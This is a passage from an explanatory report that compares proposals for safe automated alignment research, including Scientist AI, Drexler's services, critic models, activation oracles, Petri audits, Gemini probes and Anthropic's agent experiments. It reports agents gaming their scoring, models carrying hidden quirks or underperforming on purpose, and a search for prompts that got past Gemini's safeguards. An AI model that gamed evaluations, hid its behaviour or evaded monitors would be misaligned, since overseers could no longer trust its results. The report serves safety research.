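The paper lists Hubinger at Anthropic, though he began the research at MIRI, and two of his co-authors at universities, Johannes Treutlein at Berkeley and Rubi Hudson at Toronto. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) described a team he led at the company, including a member called Johannes, who may be Treutlein. The 2023 paper's acknowledgements include Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind's safety team, for useful conversations. People at both companies were therefore probably familiar with the idea, though Kaplan and Shah may not have agreed with it.

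Even so, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published seven weeks later, does not adopt the design. Hubinger's own 2025 essay recommends using whatever model the company has when it reaches the hard problems, and does not require that the model only predict. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement of July 2023 and Google DeepMind's summary of July 2026 do not propose the design, and there is no known public reply to it from either company.

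According to *The case for predictive models*, a later LessWrong post, readers mostly liked the paper but discussed it little, and its ideas "largely failed to gain traction". The post attributes this partly to the paper's length. The industry's shift toward agents probably mattered too. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies have since added much heavier reinforcement learning to build agents. A company that wanted a pure predictor would have to stop training earlier and give up many of the abilities it now sells.

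### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which is meant to make honest predictions without relying on a model's guess about who wrote a text. The paper lists several ways to make an AI less dangerous, such as restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting its actions, or shortening the period over which it can plan. Scientist AI instead keeps the knowledge and removes the goals. It would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true. Bengio and colleagues propose using it for general science, for checking the actions of AI agents, and for research on building superintelligence more safely. The third use makes it a direct alternative to the companies' automated researchers.

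Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new training method really makes a model less flattering. The system would work in three stages:

1. *Prepare the evidence.* Most texts go in as records of what someone claimed. If a paper reports that the method halves flattery, the system records that its authors said so on a certain date. Only things like direct measurements and proven statements go in as facts.
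2. *Estimate the probability.* A model called the Predictor estimates how likely it is that the method works, given the evidence. It can answer at once, or a second model can propose intermediate claims for it to weigh, such as that the test questions were too similar to the training questions.
3. *Decide what to release.* Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the answer. It first asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm.

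The first stage matters because a normal language model learns to continue whatever people write, including their mistakes and self-serving claims. *AI Safety (2026)* gives the example of a company declaring its own product safe. The system would treat the declaration as evidence that the company made the statement, and treat the product's safety as a separate question.

In the second stage, the Predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from combining earlier assumptions with the evidence. Developers would score it only on how well it explains a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after somebody uses a prediction. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training today's assistants to please people in effect trains them to "care" about the consequences of what they write,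 which leads to unintended goals.

The third stage compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from doing nothing:

excess risk = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))

Here *a* is the probability of harm if the system acts, and *b* is the probability if it does nothing. If acting raises the probability from 0.1% to 1%, the excess is about 2.3. The system withholds its answer when the excess is above a limit people have set.

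### How far the safety argument reaches

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For a seriously harmful plan to pass the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Predictors that do this should be very rare among those that training could produce, and nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

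Suppose a disaster requires 50 separate underestimates, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If they are independent, the chance of all 50 is 1 in 10⁵⁰. But if one mistaken belief about, say, computer security lowers all 50 estimates together, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. The proof therefore depends heavily on coordinated errors being rare, and the case for this is so far theoretical.

The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The 2026 paper also gives only requirements for the first stage and doesn't provide a finished method for sorting claims from facts. That is a serious gap for alignment research, where people often disagree about what an experiment measured.

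A different objection applies to using Scientist AI as a filter. The theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) imply that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. If Scientist AI is capable enough to judge the agent's work, there also seems to be little reason to use the untrusted agent at all, which is almost an argument for having Scientist AI do the research itself. A Predictor alone could assess hypotheses and suggest informative experiments, though other software would still have to run them.

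Bengio has since moved towards agents. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said the Predictor could estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and a program could then use those estimates to choose actions. Bengio believes he can extend the safety guarantees to such an agent, but the published proof covers only the Predictor. Turning the Predictor into an agent would make the system more useful as a researcher and much less limited.

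### Bengio's explanation for the lack of interest

Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because if it were, the companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also thought, from talking to people inside the leading companies, that these companies were so afraid of falling behind that they put all their attention into small changes to their current methods. In his view, they had enough money to try something different but couldn't spare the attention.

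This is one man's account of private conversations, and he has an interest in the design's success. But it fits Pachocki's description of OpenAI concentrating on a few research directions to stay at the frontier. Wiblin added that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the bet failed; a company already behind would have less to lose.

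Bengio thinks developers could reuse most of their existing data and techniques. But the training objective and data format would change, so a full-scale version would need its own training run, costing billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also notes that designs meant to be safe from the start tend to depart significantly from how leading models are usually trained.

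OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of 19 October 2026 and Google DeepMind's July 2026 summary all appeared more than a year after the first Scientist AI paper. None proposes such a system for alignment research, and none of the three companies is known to have replied publicly to Bengio. He directly opposes their plans, and his most urgent request to people at AI companies was that they stop using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI.

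### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that AI could speed up its own development without being a single agent that improves itself, the form many people expected advanced AI to take. Developers could automate research one task at a time, using many services that each do a bounded job with limited time and resources. A service can use broad knowledge and still do only one job, as when a translation service draws on knowledge of the world but only has to return a translation.

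In alignment research, one service might search the literature and another might suggest experiments. Others would write the code, look for errors and criticise the conclusions. People would choose the project and decide which results to act on. Each service would be narrow by task, in the terms used for the companies' plans. A service could also be narrow by access. The one that searches the literature, for example, does not need a model's weights.

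The services could also come from different models, so that they don't all share one model's mistakes. That benefit is lost if a company builds them all from its main model. As with Leike's chain of short tasks, much depends on who or what combines the parts. People would slow the research down, while an AI would need to understand the whole project.

Of the companies' safety leaders, Leike came closest to Drexler's idea in 2023, but he planned to use a general-purpose model throughout and to automate nearly everything. OpenAI's plans of August 2022 and July 2023, Anthropic's 2023 statement and Google DeepMind's 2026 summary do not propose building an alignment researcher from separate bounded services. None of the three companies is known to have publicly answered Drexler on this point.

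### The case that an alignment researcher must be general

Some critics think that no limited system could do the whole job. They argue that a good alignment researcher has to know about people, computer security and deception as well as machine learning, and has to plan, because a research programme consists of many experiments that build on each other. In their view, a system with this knowledge and the ability to plan could do most other intellectual work too, so it would already be general. Mowshowitz made much the same point when he denied that alignment could be a safe, isolated domain.

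The argument that alignment research requires broad knowledge is convincing, and all three designs accept it. A system can hardly test for deception without understanding well how a deceptive model would behave. But a system can know how deception works without having a reason to deceive. Bengio and colleagues base their whole design on this difference, arguing that a scientist can model an agent without being one. If they are right, a system could have the breadth that alignment research requires without the goals that make a general agent dangerous.

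Planning is harder to do without. In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith reports meeting people who think that any AI able to do serious science as well as top human experts would scheme by default. One reason they give is that serious science takes long-term planning towards goals. Carlsmith doubts that every AI involved would need to plan this way. Alignment research as a field has a long-term aim, but an individual AI could work on limited tasks with short-term targets.

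A reader of the essay saw a contradiction, because Carlsmith's standard covers every cognitive task in the field, including making sure that the pieces add up to a workable plan. Carlsmith answered that judging a long-term plan doesn't require wanting its result. Someone could spend five minutes assessing a plan in return for a piece of candy. This is a good answer for assessing plans, but it is less clear that it covers running a project for months, when the researcher has to notice that an approach is failing and change course. Carlsmith said it was safer to assume that the systems would need to make and pursue long-term plans, and that little in his essay depended on avoiding this.

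### Splitting the work into parts that people can check

The best reply to the critics is that no single system has to do everything, because much of the work splits into parts that people can check. Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual research helps to show how much of the work they can check. It sorts research by how people can tell whether the work is right, rather than by the kind of work involved, as Cotton-Barratt does. Empirical research makes predictions that an experiment can test. In conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might go wrong, experiments and formal proofs help little, so people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

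Empirical research, as Carlsmith uses the term, can still require conceptual thinking. Another reader described two measurements of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader explained the discrepancy by saying that one experiment wasn't measuring what the researchers assumed. Carlsmith agreed that coming up with such an explanation takes conceptual thinking, but he would still call the research empirical because further experiments could probably test it.

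People could check many of a limited system's results without trusting it, but the system would need more than technical skill to produce them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a first automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. They could automate empirical research first, then use it to improve the methods for supervising conceptual research. A more limited system might suit that first stage.

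But splitting has its own difficulties. Carlsmith expects that people often can't judge a paper by judging its paragraphs one at a time. He also cites a 2020 experiment by Ought, a research organisation, in which dividing up coding tasks was less efficient than giving each task to one person. Small chances of error also add up. If a project has 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such error is about 63%.

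There are also questions where people can check one answer but not the opposite one. The reader with the two measurements pointed out that people can usually confirm an AI's report that something is missing from a paper, but can't confirm a report that nothing important is missing. A service that only criticises papers could therefore be very useful without giving any assurance that a paper is sound.

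Carlsmith doesn't choose between limited and general systems for the whole field. He suggests that developers might use AI without goals of its own for some kinds of alignment research. They might even use a model that could be scheming for work that people can check very thoroughly, though he finds that option frightening and would want it to be temporary. He gave a talk on the subject at Anthropic in April 2025. None of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is known to have published a reply to what he wrote about limited systems.

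Carlsmith also mentions that AI might instead help with a narrower science, such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). The emulated people could then do the alignment research. An AI working on emulation could need less knowledge of dangerous subjects than an AI alignment researcher would. But Carlsmith worries that the work would take so long that companies would first have to slow down AI development considerably.

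## Specialised tools the developers built for alignment work

The companies' plans don't include the designs of Drexler, Bengio and Hubinger, but all three companies have built specialised AI tools for parts of their safety research. Some tools criticise another model's work or describe its internal activity in words. Others test how it behaves or search for better ways to monitor it. Nearly all are general-purpose models with some extra training, or with only a good set of instructions.

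### Models that write criticism

OpenAI published its first critique-writing model in June 2022, two months before its plan for automated alignment research, and Leike and Wu worked on both. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned general language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. One example critique points out that a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting is a video game. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In summaries written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

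Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned this model to write critiques, but it was only mildly specialised because it also wrote summaries. They trained it on both tasks together so that any information it had about mistakes when writing a summary would also be available when writing a critique. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

OpenAI's Superalignment team built a more specialised critic for computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The team started from the same GPT-4-family model as ChatGPT and trained it to review code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a second model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write reviews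 that the second model scored highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues' model, CriticGPT, is unusually easy to compare with a general model doing the same job because the two share a starting point. On the inserted bugs, contractors clearly preferred CriticGPT's reviews to ChatGPT's at every model size, and CriticGPT missed fewer bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many. They called this a naive extrapolation, and CriticGPT had also trained on bugs of this kind.

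The results on naturally occurring bugs were mixed. The basic version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which was trained with more data and computing power. When the team trained a version of ChatGPT with similar amounts of both, CriticGPT found more of the real bugs and a larger share of its complaints were correct. Specialised training was therefore a good use of those resources, but the comparison covers only the last stage of training. Both models had the same broad pretraining, and the 30-fold figure does not show how well a critic would do without it.

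CriticGPT also did surprisingly well on tasks other than code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that badly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. A system that had learned only about code could hardly have done this.

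### From a separate critic to a skill of the main model

By December 2025 OpenAI had replaced CriticGPT, a separate model for reviewing code, by training its coding model, GPT-5-Codex, to review code as well as write it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. By October 2025 the new reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. When it commented on a change, the author edited the code 52.7% of the time.

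GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reviewed code better when it could search the whole codebase and run the code, and training it specifically for review improved the results further. Keeping a reviewer narrow by restricting its access to these tools can therefore make it less effective.

Trębacz and colleagues also give a reason for specialising. A reviewer should make a comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

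benefit = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. If a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 31% chance of being correct. A program that grades code during training should be far less selective, since nobody has to read its false alarms and a missed bug teaches the model a bad habit. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both code review and training could fail at both.

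OpenAI made review for human readers a separate task in the training of one model, which keeps most of the benefit of two separate models without having to maintain a second. The reviewer also improves whenever the coding model does.

### Models that explain other models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes using GPT-4 for part of this work. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what seemed to activate each of the 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in the much older GPT-2. It then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and the score measured how well the prediction matched the neuron's real activity. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority scored poorly. People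 wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

GPT-4 got no extra training for this, so the tool is specialised only in the task it performs. OpenAI presented it as part of its effort to automate alignment research, and eventually wanted models to form and test hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would. Of OpenAI's tools, this one was therefore the most direct step towards an automated researcher. OpenAI said it liked the approach because the explanations get better as models become more intelligent, without any new method. Average scores did rise when more capable models wrote the explanations. OpenAI's reason is a clearer argument for using general-purpose models than anything in the Superalignment announcement two months later. A separately built specialist model would fall behind unless OpenAI kept rebuilding it.

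Later tools do retrain the model that does the explaining. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information that its answer may leave out. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, a mostly outside team with several Anthropic co-authors, trained models called oracles to answer questions about activations. Suppose a model has learned to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it. Researchers copy its activations into a question for the oracle, such as which word the model is hinting at, and the oracle answers in ordinary language.

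Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with a small set of extra weights added. Karvonen and colleagues made oracles from Claude Haiku 3.5 and three open models. Training used about a million examples and, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, took 90 processor-hours, far less than pretraining a new model. On the secret-word test, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%.

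Even within this one specialised job, the oracles usually did better with more varied training. An oracle trained only on questions about a model's instructions worked fairly well. Karvonen and colleagues then added yes-or-no questions about texts and practice at guessing neighbouring words from activations. The oracle with all three kinds of training scored best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

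*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. It could then answer many questions correctly without detecting anything that a person reading the text would miss. This objection is weaker for the secret-word test, where the text never contains the word.

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models to explain activations in text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to write correct explanations for them to copy. According to the LessWrong summary of the paper,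 agents with this tool did better than agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

### Teaching a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own unwanted behaviours. Three of the seven researchers were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and another three worked at the company. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known quirk, such as introducing errors when a user asks for a spelling correction. Then they trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its own quirk. They wanted the adapter to work on models whose quirks nobody knew.

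The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden bad behaviours and were trained not to disclose them. An AI agent questioned each model using one of the tools being compared, then made ten guesses about what was wrong. At least one guess was right in 59% of cases with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

In a separate experiment on smaller Qwen models, larger models were better at describing their quirks only after the extra training. Without the adapter, models of every size described their quirks less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for one more than 20 times larger.

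The adapter is useful for finding leads, but someone still has to interpret them. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned dozens of habits to score well on a flawed scoring system. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but never mentioned that it was trying to get a high score. The adapter also raised false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did this and in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. Working out that the habits share a purpose is a fuzzy task, and on AuditBench the AI agent using the tool did that kind of work.

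### Auditors without extra training

The agent in that arrangement is another kind of tool, a general model instructed to do one job. The best-known example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, and an AI agent creates a test environment and talks to the model being tested. Bloom, from December 2025, generates a set of tests for a behaviour the researcher chooses. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had built agents that could uncover a model's hidden goals and write safety tests.

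These tools are specialised for a particular task, usually only while they are doing it. Researchers can switch an audit from flattery to blackmail by changing the instructions, whereas a fine-tuned auditor might need new training examples. This flexibility matters because auditors have to look for failures nobody has seen before. In January 2026, Petri's second version added 70 new scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

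The risk that a model will recognise a test is a reason for the auditor to have broad abilities. The auditor may have to play a customer, an employee or a piece of software convincingly enough that the other model behaves as usual, and a system with a poor understanding of people would have trouble playing the customer or employee. In March 2026 Anthropic published a way to measure how easily a Petri conversation can be distinguished from a real one, and used it to study whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments helped.

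### AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, for safety research. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and a way to score the results. Language models propose changes to the program, and the system runs and scores each new version, then builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve is therefore specialised for improving programs but relies on general-purpose language models for ideas.

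Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are tiny classifiers that take Gemini's activations as input. These probes detect users asking for help with cyber attacks. Preventing misuse by users is on the edge of alignment research, but researchers could use the same methods to look for deception by a model. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in error between the starting design and the best probe the team thought possible.

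Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a tool specialised for a particular kind of task, to do part of a researcher's job, proposing designs and testing them. The team, which included Rohin Shah, concluded that automating some safety research was already possible.

AlphaEvolve needed a good deal of supervision. In another experiment, meant to find prompts that got past Gemini's safeguards, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing answers as successes. Some of the apparent progress on probes was luck, because scores varied between training runs. Kramár and colleagues advise tracking other measurements that the system isn't trying to improve. They recommend such systems for problems that people can reduce to one or a few numbers, which suits crisp tasks much better than fuzzy ones.

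AlphaProof is closer to the theorem prover that Leike imagined, but Shah and Farquhar do not say in their summary whether anyone at the company has tried it on alignment research. AlphaEvolve can be used for more alignment research because it needs only a program and a way to score it.

### Small probes against Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared the probes, which are very small specialised detectors, with a general model. They gave the same detection job to versions of Gemini that had only a written prompt. They combined all the errors into one weighted rate, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The other columns show some of the individual error rates.

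| Classifier | Missed attacks in very long texts | Missed attacks spread over a conversation | False alarms on harmless security questions | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 13.51% | 14.09% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 20.85% | 6.71% | 2.21% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 32.05% | 5.37% | 2.53% |
| Standard attention probe | 87.88% | 35.91% | 10.07% | 3.53% |
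| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 27.41% | 25.50% | 3.71% |

The best general model did slightly better overall, but the margins of error are wide and the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The standard probe was trained only on short texts and missed most attacks in long ones. AlphaEvolve's probe was also trained on short texts, but its better design largely solved that problem. Both probes were still much worse than Flash at spotting an attack that develops over several messages.

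The team got its lowest error by using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, for the roughly 8% where the probe was uncertain. This is a strong practical case for using a specialised tool, backed up by a general model, on well-defined jobs that have to run millions of times.

Of these tools, the probe comes closest to being narrow by training, since it starts with no knowledge and learns one task. But it can't work without Gemini, and it can be so small only because Gemini has already converted the text into useful numbers.

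### The comparison that is missing

CriticGPT, the Codex reviewer, the introspection adapter and the probes were each tested against a general model on the same task, and the specialised tools often did better, or nearly as well, at a much lower cost. But all of them relied on a general model's pretraining. None of the studies compared a general model with a system trained only on a restricted body of text. They also measured single tasks, such as finding a bug or naming a quirk, which are much smaller than a research project.

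A fair test would compare two models of the same size, trained with the same computing power, one on ordinary internet text and the other only on technical papers and code. Both would then get the same extra training for alignment research and the same projects. Researchers would measure the quality of the work to see how much is lost by training on narrower data. They would also measure how good each model was at manipulation, hacking and other dangerous tasks to see whether the narrower data made the model safer. Anthropic's experiments with filtering weapons information out of pretraining data show that a developer can vary this stage of training, at least on a modest scale.

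### What a tool inherits from a general model

The developers keep starting from general models because these come with broad knowledge that takes almost no extra work to obtain. The people compared with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python, but they sometimes didn't know the particular software library a program used. A model trained on much of the internet is more likely to know it. For tools that read activations, a copy of a model also has the advantage of already working with the same kind of internal numbers, which an unrelated specialist model would have to learn from scratch.

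But a tool fine-tuned from a general-purpose model also keeps capabilities that the safety argument for narrow tools assumed it would lack. Fine-tuning a model to review code doesn't train it to forget how to manipulate people, so a model that was capable enough to be dangerous before probably still is. Because larger base models made better critics, explainers and introspective models, developers also have an incentive to use the most capable one they can. In terms of OpenAI's 2022 caveat, this approach makes the tool more useful without raising the capability level at which a badly aligned model becomes dangerous.

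A tool that shares its origin with the model it checks is also a less independent check, and a misaligned model might review its own work too leniently. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this in OpenAI's automated code reviewer. Code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and after 53% of its comments on human code. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge they have no clean way to measure whether a model is learning to get around its own checks. When the reviewer had less computing time, its performance fell faster on the model's own code than on human code.

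The tools are still safer in some ways than a general agent. An oracle that only answers questions about activations doesn't need internet access or a long-term goal, and a bad answer does little harm unless someone acts on it. These protections come from limits on the tool's role, so they disappear if a developer gives the same model a broader one.

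## Experiments with general models as alignment researchers

CriticGPT and the other specialised tools each do one job within projects that people run. In two studies, from April and August 2026, Anthropic gave general-purpose models whole research projects. In both, agents built on Claude came up with training methods, tested them and decided what to try next.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

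The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small model, the teacher, judges which of two chatbot replies is better, and a larger model, the student, trains on those judgements. The teacher is often wrong, so the research problem is to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

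PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The result is the student's score after training on the teacher's judgements, and the ceiling is its score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 64.6 has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4 has a PGR of 0.97.

Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The teacher and student were open Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

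The comparison somewhat favored the agents. The people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started with the people's code and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which let them fit their methods to the test. Even so, the improvement was very large, and tests on other data suggest that much of it was real.

For those tests, Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best methods for judging chat replies and applied them to mathematical solutions and computer code, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

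### The test on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. According to the technical report, this method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, so the test provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless calls the tested method the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished.

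The failure is easier to understand with an example of how the method works. It treats each of the teacher's judgements as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on pairs like this one. The untrained student leans the other way and gives A only a 40% chance of being better. Combining the two gives

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

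so the student trains on a 61% chance that A is better, not on a flat verdict for A. The method then repeats the calculation with the partly trained student's opinions. If the untrained student has no preference and gives each reply 50%, the formula returns 70%, which is simply the teacher's reliability, and the student's own knowledge has corrected nothing.

The result was similar with Sonnet 4, whose preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, without letting the model reason before choosing. They also concluded that the agents tend to propose ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. In both of Anthropic's studies, some agents tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

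Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a good solution could help automate other research. If a weak model could reliably train a stronger one in any field, developers could use that method to train agents on tasks that nobody can grade well, such as deciding the scope of a research project. The problem was also unusually easy to automate because it has a single objective score. Anthropic warned that success on this problem did not make its models "general-purpose alignment scientists".

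### Why the August study relied on benchmarks

In August, Chen and colleagues moved from one research problem to ten kinds of bad behaviour. They chose behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, partly for safety, citing the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is most dangerous on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they do it. It is much harder to tell whether an experiment on today's models is evidence about the honesty of a future one. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval on such questions, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to check properly.

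Bowkis and colleagues also see a problem in combining results. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a new model is safe, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰). If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, so a company could become far too confident even if no single paper contained a mistake.

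A benchmark avoids some of this because nobody has to judge each new method by eye, but somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues did this by hand, inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the measures themselves, and a flaw in a measure would then carry over into all the research that used it.

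Chen, Wen and Kirchner originally titled their August study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and wrote that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. In the revised version, they removed "reliably" from the title and "objective" from this argument, which more accurately reflects the role of human judgement.

### Results on ten alignment failures

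The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The researchers did not allow the agents to train a model on answers from Claude or any larger model. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

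The table shows what share of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed. The last two columns compare the agents with human researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Human ideas | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
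| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | None | – |
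| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | None | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The winning method for deception is an example of the agents' work. The target model could name Australia's capital when asked directly, but would go along with a text that called it Sydney. The agent wrote pairs of training examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model learned to continue the true text and correct the false one. Without the true examples, it might simply have learned to contradict people. The agent also included examples of harmless formatting instructions so that the model would not start ignoring everything a user added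 to a question.

In further tests, models trained with the highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri audits of one, three or five turns, the trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

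But higher benchmark scores did not always mean much safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking for deception and prompt injection, scoring them from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Mid-ranked methods had therefore already achieved most of the improvement. This could be because the benchmarks could not guide further improvement or because such small models could not become much safer, and the study does not establish which.

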